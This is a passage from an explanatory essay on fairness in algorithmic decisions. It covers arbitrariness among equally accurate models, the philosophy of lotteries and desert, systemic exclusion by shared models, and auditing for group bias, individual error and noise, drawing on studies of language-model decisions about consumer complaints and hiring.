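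The lowest-score policy also becomes more lenient as models are added, because another model can lower a person's score but never raise it. If the benefits agency ran its noisy system three times on each claim and flagged only people flagged in all three runs, it would wrongly flag about one honest person instead of 80, but it would catch only 102 of the 200 frauds. A majority vote of the three runs would wrongly flag about 22 honest people and catch 179 frauds. The lowest-score policy is easier to defend when, as in Catalonia, the models mostly agree and the dispute concerns borderline cases. Even then, somebody has to decide how many models to include, and that choice could be as arbitrary as picking one model.

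### Did the choice of model affect college admissions?

When a model only advises a person, its arbitrariness might not affect the decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this at a selective American university that received 19,545 applications in its 2022 regular admissions round. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on a model's estimate of the chance of admission.

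The researchers trained one model on the previous year's applications and another on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Across all applicants, the scores differed by 1.5 points on average. For each application, a random draw determined which model's score the officers saw. The university had no clear reason to prefer either model. If it had known that one was worse, deliberately showing officers that model's scores for some applicants would have been unethical.

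Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect didn't grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, and it didn't appear among applicants who had received a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

The experiment rules out an effect of more than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of one point would have changed their chances by about a quarter. We can conclude that the officers didn't simply follow the scores, but some applicants may still have lost places because of which model the draw selected.

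Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. The officers may have given the scores little weight, or they may have taken them seriously but recognised that small differences meant little. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the officers were experienced, they read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never admitted or rejected anyone on the score alone. The invented agency has no such safeguards, because it stops payments as soon as its system flags someone. The DWP's arrangement falls between the two. Its staff never see the score, so it can't sway them, but the model still determines which requests they review, apart from the random sample.

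The result also doesn't show that the admissions decisions themselves were free of chance. Two officers might have disagreed about the same application whichever score they saw.

### Reporting disagreement to the people who use a system

Frohnapfel and colleagues want developers to make disagreement visible for each person. Their conflict ratio is the share of similarly accurate models that disagree with the majority:

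conflict ratio = min(B₀, B₁) / B

A split of 90 to 10 gives 0.1, and an even split gives 0.5, the maximum. The ratio contains the same information as self-consistency but is easier to explain to an official or a claimant, since 0.1 means one model in ten would have decided the other way.

Frohnapfel and colleagues connect the proposal to the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. The high-risk category includes many systems used in education, employment and access to essential public services. Developers of these systems must document "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons" and, when appropriate, tell the organisations that use them about the systems' performance for specific persons. Frohnapfel and colleagues read these provisions as requiring developers to assess performance for individuals as well as on average. They argue that if equally accurate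 models give conflicting predictions for someone, none of them can make a reliable prediction about that person.

Their reading is plausible but not the only one. In the Act, both provisions continue with "or groups of persons", which the paper omits from its quotations. A developer could therefore argue that it complies by reporting accuracy for groups, such as men and women or older and younger applicants. The Act doesn't mention conflict ratios, and the technical standards that will spell out its accuracy rules may not either. Frohnapfel and colleagues present the ratio as one possible way to comply.

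There is also time to settle the matter. When they wrote, most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, but the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

A developer can't calculate the ratio in advance for people whose data it doesn't have. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore suggest that the developer supply a set of alternative models along with the main one, so that the organisation using the system can calculate the ratio for each new case. If the ratio is high, the organisation should involve a person instead of relying on the prediction alone. They acknowledge that this would go beyond what the Act currently requires of such organisations.

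The method seems practical to run. For simple decision trees, a computer can list every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. On a version of the COMPAS data, there were more than two million such models, and for 52% of defendants, at least one model's prediction differed from the others. In a sample of only 500 models, trained in the ordinary way, predictions differed for 48% of defendants.

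It is less clear which models should count as similarly accurate. In their main experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues included any model within ten percentage points of the best. When the best model was right for 78% of people, a model that was right for only 68% was still included. An agency could reasonably reply that it had good reason not to use the less accurate model. A narrower margin would make each disagreement between models harder to dismiss, but would probably also reveal fewer disagreements.

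A person would also need to know that a low conflict ratio can accompany a wrong decision. An honest claimant flagged by the noisy system could ask the agency to rerun it many times. About nine runs in ten would let the payment through, which would be good evidence for an appeal. But an honest claimant whose account number ends in 7 would get a conflict ratio of zero if the alternative models had learned the same quirk, and the agency might wrongly treat that as proof of fraud.

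## Whether lotteries and noisy decisions are unfair

The noisy system flags one in ten honest claimants by chance, as if by lottery. People often regard a lottery as the fairest way to decide. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) mentions schools that admit pupils by lottery and hospitals that used lotteries to allocate Covid-19 treatments. Yet a judge whose sentences depend on mood is a common example of unfairness. Both kinds of decision depend on chance, so chance alone can't explain why we approve of the lotteries and condemn the judge.

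Openness doesn't fully explain it either. Suppose a court spun a wheel to sentence every bank robber to between three and eleven years. All robbers would face the same odds and know them in advance, but hardly anyone would think this fair.

### What a lottery does for the people who lose it

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that judging a decision only by how much good it does leaves out fairness. Suppose Ann and Bryant will both die without a certain medicine, and a doctor has one dose. Giving it to Ann, giving it to Bryant and tossing a coin would each save one life, so by that standard a lottery adds nothing. But most people, Diamond argued, feel that the toss is better than simply picking someone.

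Broome's *Fairness* (1991) explains why it might be better. Some of the reasons for giving a good to a person are duties owed to that person, which Broome calls claims. A claim can come from need, a right or a debt of gratitude. If Ann is a singer whose recovery would delight her fans, that is a reason to save her, but it isn't a claim of hers. On this theory, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

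Ann and Bryant have equal claims to the medicine, so perfectly fair treatment would give them equal amounts, which is possible only if neither gets any. Broome accepts this consequence. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that claims create two separate requirements. Fairness requires us to satisfy claims proportionally, while the rest of morality requires us to satisfy them. The doctor should therefore save one patient, even though that is less fair than letting both die.

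A coin toss reduces the unfairness without removing it. One patient still gets all the medicine and the other gets none, but both had the same chance. Broome calls the chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. Some philosophers took this to mean that a chance can substitute for the medicine, and they objected that it can't. Piller thinks they misread the theory. Giving people equal chances is one way to treat them equally, and giving them equal amounts is another. A doctor who tosses a coin gives the patients equal chances but not equal amounts, and the toss does nothing to satisfy the loser's claim.

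So a lottery isn't always worth holding. Piller describes siblings who can't agree on a family outing and would each rather stay at home than see the other win the toss. If an outing matters less than equal treatment, the parents should keep everyone at home, but when a life is at stake, the doctor should toss the coin.

### A lottery weighted by need

When claims differ in strength, Broome proposes a weighted lottery. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, gives the formula for a single good that can't be divided. If s is the strength of a person's claim, then:

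chance of person i = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Suppose Ann, Bryant and Carmen have claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to one dose. These add up to 1, so their chances are 50%, 30% and 20%. The doctor could put ten balls in a bag, five marked for Ann, three for Bryant and two for Carmen, and draw one. Only the ratios matter, so claims of 5, 3 and 2 would give the same chances.

When there are two doses, Jain and colleagues draw one winner at a time and recalculate the chances of everyone who remains. Ann then gets a dose 84% of the time, Bryant 68% and Carmen 49%. Exact proportionality would require 100%, 60% and 40%. Broome doesn't mean "proportion" that precisely, but he insists that stronger claims count for more and that weaker ones still count for something.

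The weighted lottery can save fewer lives. Suppose the three numbers are also the patients' chances of surviving with the dose, and that none of them will survive without it. If doctors faced 100 such choices and always treated the patient in Ann's position, they would save about 50 people. With the weighted lottery they would save about 38, because 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Anyone who defends the lottery here must think that giving the other patients a chance is worth losing about 12 lives. Broome doesn't have to defend it, because the theory allows other considerations to outweigh fairness.

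The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be unfair as well as costly. If one person needs a medicine to save a life and another needs it to save a little finger, giving the second person even a one in 1,000 chance seems wrong. Piller suggests a cleaner case, in which both people would benefit equally. Two colleagues finish a job early, and one of them can go home. A lottery seems right if one did only slightly more of the work, but if one did far more, a lottery that let the other go home would seem unfair. Piller argues that the theory allows both verdicts, because when someone with a much weaker claim wins, the unfairness of the outcome can outweigh the fairness of having given everyone a chance.

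Two other critics, James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood, doubt that anyone could set the odds. We know that a life matters more than an arm and an arm more than a finger, but nobody can say how many times more, and fairness can't require the impossible. Sharadin replies that we need only relative strengths, which are sometimes obvious, as when two patients will both die without the medicine. The objection would also apply to divisible goods such as grain, since dividing grain in proportion to claims requires comparing the claims. A theory of what fairness requires doesn't have to explain how to measure claims.

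This defends the theory well but gives little help to an official who has to set the lottery's weights. Always choosing the strongest claim is easier, because the official only has to rank the claims. But when two claims are close, rough estimates do less damage in a weighted lottery than in a ranking. If an official revises one person's claim from 0.31 to 0.29 and a rival's is 0.30, that person goes from being certain of the good to having no chance of it under the ranking, while in a weighted lottery between the two their chance falls by less than two percentage points.

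### Does noise treat like cases differently?

Critics usually object that noise makes officials treat like cases differently. For example, two honest claimants send the agency identical files, and it pays only one of them.

Creel and Hellman, who argued that a bank doesn't wrong a good borrower by an isolated mistake, think this complaint adds nothing new. They draw on the legal scholar Peter Westen, who pointed out in 1982 that people are alike or unalike only for some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets are alike to a widget factory and unalike to a men's basketball team. If the factory's software chooses the woman and rejects the man, his complaint is really that the software is less accurate than it could be, since it rejected a good worker.

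The principle is also less definite than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both sides in the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it. One side could say that people equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, and the other that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend. An agency could also satisfy the principle by making the same mistake about everyone.

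But some complaints about unequal treatment are not about accuracy. Suppose any sentence from five to seven years would be defensible for a certain kind of robbery. One robber gets five years, and another, equally guilty, gets seven from a different judge. Neither sentence is a mistake, so greater accuracy wouldn't remove the difference, yet the second robber has an understandable complaint. Bryant also has a complaint if the doctor simply gives the only dose to Ann. Treating Ann isn't an error, but it ignores Bryant's equally strong claim.

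These cases have more than one acceptable outcome, but for an honest claimant the only acceptable outcome is that the agency pays. Creel and Hellman therefore seem mostly right about the agency's noisy system. Its main fault is that it stops payments to honest people, which it does exactly as often as the fixed-error system.

### Lewis's lottery for criminals

Lewis asks in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* whether a lottery could be a just way to punish people. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill, but by luck Dee hits and Dum misses. The law punishes Dee far more severely, although the two were equally wicked and dangerous.

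Lewis tries to make sense of this by imagining a court that punishes attackers by exposing them to the same risk they imposed on their victims. An attacker who exposed a victim to an 80% chance of death has to draw from ten straws, eight of which mean execution. Lewis then changes the procedure in steps. First, an official draws the straw before the trial. Next, the official re-enacts the crime instead of drawing a straw, and the attacker dies if the stand-in victim does. Finally, the original crime serves as its own re-enactment, so the attacker dies if the victim died and otherwise gets a short prison sentence, which is roughly what the law already does. Lewis sees no difference in justice between these steps, and concludes that our present practice is exactly as just as an open lottery.

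In a short dialogue, a defender and a critic argue about whether an open lottery would be just. The defender says that everyone faces the same odds, and the critic answers that some die and others go free. The defender attributes that difference to luck, but the critic replies that we chose to subject them to luck. The critic adds that equal treatment must mean more than finding one description that fits what we do to everybody. The defender agrees, but points out that we happily accept lotteries in other matters. Lewis thinks the defender is winning the argument but the critic is probably right, and admits to not understanding why.

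One possible reason comes from Broome's theory, on which a lottery makes sense when we can't give people equal amounts, or can do so only by sacrificing a lot. A court can easily give Dee and Dum ten years each. If it makes them draw straws instead, it creates an inequality that it could have avoided. The same is true of sentencing bank robbers by spinning a wheel.

The agency could adapt the defender's argument and say that every honest claimant faced the same 10% risk, but not all of Lewis's case applies to it. Lewis counts a disguised lottery as a lottery only if it is common knowledge that the punishment carries a risk, and in his imagined court the risk matches the seriousness of the crime. The agency's claimants don't know they are in a draw, and their 10% risk doesn't match anything they did.

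### Can the guilty complain that others escaped?

Chance also decides which fraudulent claimants the noisy system catches. It catches about 160 of the 200, and the other 40 keep their money although they are no less guilty. American lawyers and philosophers have argued about a much graver version of this problem in the death penalty. According to *The Ultimate Punishment* (van den Haag, 1986), the United States had about 20,000 homicides in an average year, courts sentenced fewer than 300 murderers to death, and no more than 30 had been executed in any recent year.

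Van den Haag defends the death penalty and doesn't think this pattern wrongs the people who are executed. He argues that guilt is personal, so the only question is whether the person in front of the court deserves the punishment. Sparing others who deserve it may be a failure of justice, but it isn't an injustice to the person who is punished. Avraham and Statman point out that, on this view, a convict may protest that somebody else has escaped punishment, but has no more standing to do so than anyone else.

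Van den Haag goes further and says that the punishment would still be just if a lottery picked which of the guilty would die, or if courts executed guilty Black people and spared guilty white people. He concedes that both practices would violate the Constitution. The two cases seem different, because the courts in the second decide that a Black convict's life matters less than a white convict's, while a lottery involves no such decision. A Black convict can object to that decision without denying any guilt.

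Nathanson (1985) takes the other side in *Does It Matter if the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?* Some US Supreme Court justices had objected that race and money influenced who was sentenced to death, and others that the penalty fell on a tiny and almost random share of murderers. Nathanson argues that legal analysis and empirical studies should shake our confidence that the courts can pick out the murderers who deserve to die, and that without that confidence we shouldn't execute anyone.

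This argument resembles Creel and Hellman's because it turns a complaint about unequal treatment into one about accuracy. That makes it effective against van den Haag, who accepts that desert is what matters. But it works only if the randomness is a sign that the courts can't judge desert. If 300 murderers all clearly deserved to die and a clerk drew 30 of their names, the draw would give no reason to doubt the courts' judgment of desert, and a critic would have to object to the inequality itself.

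Supporters of the death penalty also reply that all punishment is somewhat arbitrary, so the argument would justify abolishing prisons too. Nathanson answers that death is far more severe than any other punishment and doesn't appear necessary for public safety. This suggests that how much chance we should tolerate depends on the harm at stake and on whether we could do without the practice.

The 160 fraudulent claimants therefore have at most a weak complaint. They weren't entitled to the money, and losing it is far less serious than being executed. The 80 honest people have a complaint without comparing themselves with anyone. Even van den Haag thinks that punishing the innocent is unjust by definition.

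### What separates a fair lottery from noise

Lotteries that seem fair have features that noise usually lacks. The participants have comparable claims to something that can't go to everyone. Somebody knows the odds and can justify them. The organiser announces the procedure beforehand, and the result has no hidden connection with a person's group or wealth. The agency's two random systems do badly by these standards, for different reasons.

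| Condition | Noisy system | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable claims to something scarce | No: the agency can pay every honest claimant | No: the same, and it treats honest and fraudulent claimants alike |
| Known and justified odds | No: nobody chose the 10% or could defend it | Known (24%), but hard to justify |
| Declared procedure | No | Yes |
| No hidden link to group or wealth | Yes in the example, but often not in practice | Yes, if the draw is truly random |

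Scarcity matters most. The doctor tosses a coin because there is only one dose, whereas the agency owes every honest claimant a payment and has the money. It can't excuse a missed payment by saying that everybody had an equal chance of missing one. Another fault of the lottery is that it ignores how strong people's claims are, giving honest and fraudulent claimants the same 76% chance of keeping their money. In the noisy system, honest claimants have a 90% chance and fraudulent claimants a 20% chance, which is closer to what Broome recommends.

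If a flag led only to a review, the lottery would be easier to defend, because investigators' time is scarce and a review is a small burden. People accept airport checks in which everyone's bags are scanned, although some passengers are much more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a case in which ignoring differences between people seems fair. The agency would still find only 48 frauds in a random draw of 240 claims, compared with 160 using its other systems.

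A lottery's organiser sets the odds and can be asked to defend them. The agency could discover the noisy system's 10% by running it many times, but it could then largely repair the fault by taking a majority vote of many runs. An agency that knows this and keeps the noise is choosing to stop payments for no reason.

Declaring the procedure lets people check that the organiser followed it. It also lets a claimant chosen by lot know that the agency doesn't suspect them of anything, whereas a claimant flagged by the noisy system has apparently been accused of fraud. If an agency announced that its software stops the payments of one in ten honest claimants at random, the announcement would help people prepare and appeal, but it wouldn't give them any reason to accept the losses.

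Hidden links are the hardest to rule out. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that when people have equal claims, a lottery is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences. The same reason can favour setting up a lottery deliberately instead of relying on a "natural" one, such as noise, that might be biased. Jain and colleagues reject the idea that human inconsistency spreads opportunities around well enough, because social prejudice often concentrates the bad outcomes on people from marginalised groups.

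Wealth can also affect who suffers from noise. Suppose flagged claimants could pay a lawyer to demand a second run of the noisy system. An honest person able to do so would cut their risk of losing a payment from 10% to 1%. An honest person who couldn't afford the lawyer would still face a 10% risk, even though the odds in each run would be the same for everyone.

### The same people every year, or different ones

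The agency's fixed-error and noisy systems look equally bad in a single year because each flags 80 of the 800 honest people. Suppose the same people claim for five years and the noisy system makes a fresh draw each time. The chance that it never flags a particular honest person is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it should flag about 328 of the 800 (41%) at least once.

| Wrong flags in five years | Fixed-error system | Noisy system (expected) |
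|---|---|---|
| None | 720 people | 472 people |
| One | 0 | 262 |
| Two | 0 | 58 |
| Three or four | 0 | 7 |
| Five | 80 | Almost nobody (0.008) |
| Total wrong flags | 400 | 400 |

Which system is fairer depends partly on how the harm builds up. Suppose people can survive one or two missed payments but lose their homes after three. The fixed-error system would then make 80 people homeless, and the noisy one about seven. If a single missed payment were enough for an eviction, the fixed-error system would still make 80 people homeless, but the noisy one would make 328 homeless. If the only harm from each missed payment were the loss of £400, honest people would lose £160,000 in total under either system. The fixed-error system would take £2,000 from each of 80 people, while most of those harmed by the noisy system would lose £400.

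Walden's argument in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance* casts doubt on the idea that the noisy system is fairer because it gives every honest person the same chance, while the fixed-error system condemns some people from the start. Walden considers a rescuer who can save either one person or a larger group, and who might toss a coin to be fair to the one. But chance may already have decided who was in the larger group, and Walden argues that if a coin toss is fair, that earlier accident should count as a lottery too.

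The same could be true of account numbers. If banks assign them at random, every claimant once had a one in ten chance of getting a number ending in 7. The fixed-error system then also rests on a fair draw, held when the person opened the account. The difference is that the fixed-error system uses one draw for all five years, while the noisy system uses five. That seems a good reason to prefer the noisy system when repeated losses are especially harmful, but not a reason to call only the noisy system a lottery and the fixed-error system a prejudice. Saunders's warning about natural lotteries also applies here, since a bank might issue numbers by branch, and branches serve different neighbourhoods.

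The comparison also depends on when chance enters. If a random seed determined which honest people a model misjudged, a developer who retrained it with new seeds would see the errors fall on different people. But if the agency kept one model for five years, the same people would lose their payments every year.

### When every lender uses the same model

The arithmetic is the same for five banks as for five years. Suppose each bank wrongly turns down 10% of good borrowers. If the banks' mistakes are independent, all five will turn down only one good borrower in 100,000. If they all use the same model, all five will turn down one in ten.

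This is systemic exclusion, which is what worries Creel and Hellman about arbitrary algorithms. In their view, a single bank that turns down a good borrower for a silly reason wrongs nobody. But if every bank turns the borrower down for the same silly reason, the borrower can't get a loan at all. Losing access to a whole area of life, such as work or credit, is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule can't provide one. Even an accurate rule might not, since its accuracy may show only that excluding the person is profitable.

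Buying from different suppliers may not help, because models from different companies can exclude the same people if the companies trained them on data with the same quirk, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In hiring, many employers share a supplier. Jain and colleagues cite a report that over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use hiring software from one firm, HireVue.

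Creel and Hellman's remedy is to add chance on purpose. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and an equally accurate model finds all except Alice. If five employers all use the model that misses Juan, he has no chance of an interview. If each employer picks one of the two models at random, he has a 31 in 32 chance of getting at least one interview, and so does Alice. The employers lose nothing, because the models are equally good. But the draws have to be separate, because if a software company made one draw for all its customers, either Juan or Alice would still be shut out everywhere.

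Jain and colleagues extend this into a general case for allocating scarce goods partly by lottery when predictions are uncertain. In one version, the people with the strongest claims get half the places outright, and a weighted lottery among the next strongest fills the rest. In simulations with places for a quarter of the applicants, this lowered by about 2% the expected share of places that went to people who would benefit. With more than two decision-makers, it also cut by more than 20% the share of people whom all of them rejected.

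They also tested the idea on Swiss records from 2003 of 78,294 unemployed people who had received no special help. The task was to pick the quarter most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year, as an agency might if it had few places on a training course. About 44% of the whole group stayed unemployed that long, compared with 63% of the people the models ranked highest.

One version uses the disagreement between models to set the odds. The researchers trained 11 models on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter got a place. Anyone whom only some of the models put there entered a lottery, with better odds the more models had put them there. With random forests, the lottery allocated 32% of the places among 15% of the people. The share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

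This turns noise into something much closer to a fair lottery. The places are scarce, the odds reflect the evidence about each person, and the agency could publish the method. The lottery sacrifices little because the models could barely distinguish the people in the draw. It would sacrifice more if the models could distinguish them reliably, as it did with Ann, Bryant and Carmen. A lottery also creates no new places, so it helps people whom everyone would otherwise reject by taking some offers from people who would have had several.

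Jain and colleagues don't think courts should randomise verdicts, because a defendant's claim to a correct verdict doesn't compete with anyone else's. The same reasoning applies to the agency. It may draw lots for places on a training course, but not to decide whether an honest person receives a benefit, because honest people aren't competing with each other for benefits.

People may dislike a lottery even where there is a good argument for one. Saunders notes a considerable public outcry when schools in England began to allocate places by lottery. In 2025 Anna Meyer and colleagues published *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, a survey about what should happen when equally good models disagree about a person. Respondents strongly opposed choosing the outcome at random, but they also strongly opposed simply using one of the models. These views are compatible,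 because someone whose case divides the models may reasonably want it reviewed again before the outcome is left to chance, and a lottery is easier to accept once a review has failed to settle the case.

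## Auditing for all three failings, and where remedies conflict

Running the noisy system again would clear most of the honest people it flagged, but the fixed-error system would flag the same 80 each time. An agency so needs to know which failing its system has before choosing a remedy. A single audit can identify the failing if it measures group bias, individual error and arbitrariness separately.

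### One complaint in 36 styles

Priest separated two of the three failings in a study of complaints about American financial firms. The study used 1,000 real complaints from a public database. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. The styles covered every combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social status.

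Three systems then chose whether to take no action, offer a correction without money, or award money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each made decisions on their own rewrites. The third system, Jev, returns a probability for each option instead of text. Priest set a threshold at which Jev awarded money as often as the GPT model that had written the rewrites.

Complaints in an older, college-educated or higher-status style tended to get slightly more generous remedies. The gaps in how often people got money were all below 0.5 percentage points. Individual decisions varied much more:

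| System | Two versions of a complaint get different monetary decisions | Complaints on which the 36 versions do not all agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

The gap between two styles can be small even when many decisions change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose switching 1,000 complaints from one style to another wins money for 21 people and loses it for 17. The gap between the styles is 0.4 percentage points, but the decision has changed for 38 people, or 3.8%.

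The 3.8% is also larger than it sounds, because most complaints get no money in any style. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to 8.6% of the versions, so if one version of a complaint wins money, another version will fail to win it about 22% of the time (half of 3.8%, divided by 8.6%).

Small gaps would mean little if the systems ignored what people wrote. To check this, Priest added a documented bank error to some complaints and changed others so that the writer was at fault. These changes made a difference 49 to 387 times as large as the same system's largest style gap.

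The rewrites may also have changed the facts. Two other language models compared a sample of them with the originals. One flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of versions and the other in 11.7%, but they seldom flagged the same versions. Among the versions that passed both checks, GPT-4o-mini's answers still contradicted each other 94% as often as before. For Jev the estimate was 92%, but it was too imprecise to rule out that altered facts caused much of the instability.

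### Where the variation came from

Priest also estimated how much of the variation in Jev's probabilities came from the social styles. A small invented example shows the method. Suppose two models each rewrite one complaint in a young and an old style, and Jev gives these probabilities of a monetary remedy:

| | Young style | Old style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rewriter | 9% | 13% | 11% |
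| Second rewriter | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Average | 15% | 17% | 16% |

1. The four scores differ from the overall average of 16 by −7, −3, 5 and 5. The squares of these differences average 27, which is the variance to explain.
2. The averages for the two styles differ from 16 by −1 and 1, so style accounts for 1 of the 27.
3. The averages for the two rewriters differ from 16 by −5 and 5, so the choice of rewriter accounts for 25.
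4. Style and rewriter together predict scores of 10, 12, 20 and 22. Each real score is one point away from its prediction, which accounts for the last 1.

The last part could come from the chance wording of each version, or from a style that matters only when one of the models does the rewriting.

The full analysis covers all 1,000 complaints and adds a third factor, the order in which the question lists the three remedies. It also allows for the fact that averages differ a little by chance. Priest's estimates are:

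| Source of variation between versions of a complaint | Share |
|---|---|
| Social style, with the same effect in both models' rewrites | 1.6% |
| Which model rewrote the complaint | 47% |
| Wording of a single version, or a style effect with only one rewriter | 39% |
| Order of the options and repeated scoring | 12% |

Even the 1.6% comes mostly from styles that help some complaints and hurt others. Styles that push all complaints in the same direction account for only 0.04%. The group gaps can still do harm, because a small push in one direction affects the same kinds of people every time. But an auditor who compared one old-sounding letter with one young-sounding letter would mostly be measuring differences in wording unrelated to age.

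The study can't measure individual error, because nobody established which remedy each person deserved. The database records what firms did, and the firms may have been wrong. A system that refuses a complainant money in all 36 styles is perfectly stable, but the complainant may still have been entitled to a refund. To measure error, experienced complaint handlers could decide a sample of cases without seeing the systems' answers. Several handlers would have to judge each case, because they would probably disagree, as the federal judges did.

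### How noise can pass for group bias

Suppose the agency's noisy system treats six groups alike. Each group has 400 honest claimants, and the system wrongly flags about 40 of them, with a standard deviation of 6. To estimate how much of the difference between groups is noise, an auditor runs the system twice on one group, and the two counts differ by about 7. The highest and lowest counts among the six groups differ by about 15, so the auditor could wrongly conclude that the groups differ by twice as much as noise can explain.

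The mistake is to compare the difference between two results with the widest difference among six. *AgentFairBench*, which tests how language models decide about people with different names, gives the expected range of k scores when only noise separates them:

E[range] = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

F(x) is the chance that a single score is no higher than x. A point x lies between the lowest and highest of the k scores unless they are all below it or all above it. The formula adds up, over every x, the chance that x lies between the lowest and highest scores. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected range is 1.13σ for two scores and 2.53σ for six, which is 2.25 times as wide.

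The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. Two runs of the noisy system disagree about an honest claimant 18% of the time, but six runs are not unanimous 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶ − 0.1⁶). This is also why Priest's 36 versions disagreed about far more complaints than two versions did.

An early draft of *AgentFairBench* made this mistake when it treated a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. The corrected version uses a matched noise baseline. It submits each profile several times with the same name to see how much the score varies, then simulates six groups that differ only by that much noise. Of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt, 32 had a spread above the two-run baseline, but only ten exceeded the six-group baseline. Most of those ten involved a model that nearly always gave the same score on repeated runs, which made the baseline too small to be reliable.

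The corrected version also uses a permutation test. Each profile has six versions, identical except for a name that suggests a race and sex. If the names make no difference, any of the six scores could have belonged to any of the groups. A program shuffles the group labels within each profile 10,000 times, each time recalculating every group's average across the profiles and recording the gap between the highest and lowest averages. If only 1% of the shuffles produce a gap as wide as the real one, the p-value is about 0.01. The test must use group averages because shuffling the labels within a profile can't change the gap between its highest and lowest scores.

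The two methods can disagree. In two of the 34 combinations in the main analysis, the spread was clearly wider than noise would explain, but the groups had no consistent order. In four others, all in hiring, the spread was not clearly wider than noise would explain, but the order was consistent enough to pass the permutation test. Candidates with white male names had the lowest average in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. Group bias is a systematic difference, so the permutation test is the better evidence of it. But the test doesn't establish which group differs, and with five names per group the researchers couldn't separate the effects of race and sex from those of particular names.

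### How numerical settings change an audit

An audit's result can also depend on how a computer does the arithmetic. For example, Zhang and Chu's employment model passed a test of equal treatment only after it was compressed. Compression reduced the gap between men and women from 5.7 percentage points to 4.2, below the limit of 5, but the compressed model also classified more people as employed. When Zhang and Chu made both versions classify the same number of people as employed, the compressed model's gap was 5.4 points and it failed, so most of the apparent improvement came from classifying more people as employed.

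Numerical settings can also affect many individuals. A smaller language model flagged about 10% of 19,938 hospital stays as likely to lead to readmission, and a compressed version changed 822 of the decisions. In another test, an Apple chip's default arithmetic pushed scores near the threshold in one direction. This changed 31 employment decisions, affecting 27 of the 38 men but only 4 of the 33 women whose scores were close enough to the threshold. A rounding error can therefore produce a difference between groups, though Zhang and Chu use this example to explain how that happens, not to prove a disparity.

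They recommend that the auditor, not the company under audit, list the permitted hardware, software and precision settings before any scoring. The auditor should then run the model at least twice under each and report the range of results separately from the uncertainty due to a limited sample. For the smaller language model and two non-language models, compression changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail results that the sample had already left in doubt at the main thresholds, and none of the other 43.

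### The minimum design

An auditor needs verified outcomes to measure error, group labels to measure group bias, and repeated runs to measure arbitrariness. The agency's four systems would give these results:

| System | Honest people wrongly flagged | False positive rate (A / B) | Chance that two runs disagree about an honest person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 80 | 5% / 15% | 0% |
| Fixed-error | 80 | 10% / 10% | 0% |
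| Noisy | 80 | 10% / 10% | 18% |
| Lottery | 192 | 24% / 24% | 36% |

An auditor who checked only for a gap between A and B would fail only the skewed system and would pass even the lottery, which wrongly flags 192 people. An auditor who checked only stability would pass the skewed and fixed-error systems. One who only counted mistakes couldn't tell the skewed, fixed-error and noisy systems apart.

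Measuring all three failings on the same people gives more information than three separate audits. Repeated runs on verified honest claimants show whether the mistakes fall on the same people each time, and also make group bias easier to detect. In one run, 43 wrong flags in A and 37 in B could easily be chance, because the standard deviation of the difference is about 8.5. If the gap still averages six over ten runs, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard deviation of that average is 2.7.

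The auditor has to decide what to vary between runs. Running the same model again on the same file detects only the randomness that enters while it runs. To find out whether a random seed, the choice of training data or the wording of a letter determined the outcome, the auditor must change that too. It is best to change one thing at a time, as Priest did with repeated scoring and the order of the options, because changing everything at once shows that decisions are unstable but not how to stabilise them.

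Verification will usually cost the most, because an investigator has to find out whether each claimant is honest, while running the system ten times on 1,000 claims takes only computer time. An agency could therefore rerun the system on every claim but investigate only a random sample.

### Rewriting complaints in a standard style

A remedy for one failing may do nothing for another. Priest tried to remove the effect of social style by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite complaints in plain, polite and chronological English before the systems decided them. When decisions were scored from 0 (no action) to 2 (money), this cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%. The gaps in who got money shrank proportionally less, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for status. A repeat on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the improvement.

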